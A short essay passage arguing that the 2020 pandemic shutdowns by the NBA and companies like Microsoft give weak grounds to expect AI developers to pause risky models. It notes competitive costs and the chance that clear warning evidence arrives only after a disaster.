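The argument against expecting AI developers to act similarly is that almost nothing in 2020 tested whether a company would bear a large cost for long to protect outsiders. Silver expected a pause of weeks, and Microsoft's engineers kept working. By the time the costs had grown, most competitors had stopped as well, and governments had ordered many of them to stay closed. An AI developer that pauses for months may lose customers to its rivals. It can also keep selling a risky model, whereas the NBA could not keep playing with its teams in quarantine. The leagues were also lucky that one sick player revealed a much larger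 danger while there was still time to act. An AI developer that waits for equally clear evidence may not get it until a disaster happens.
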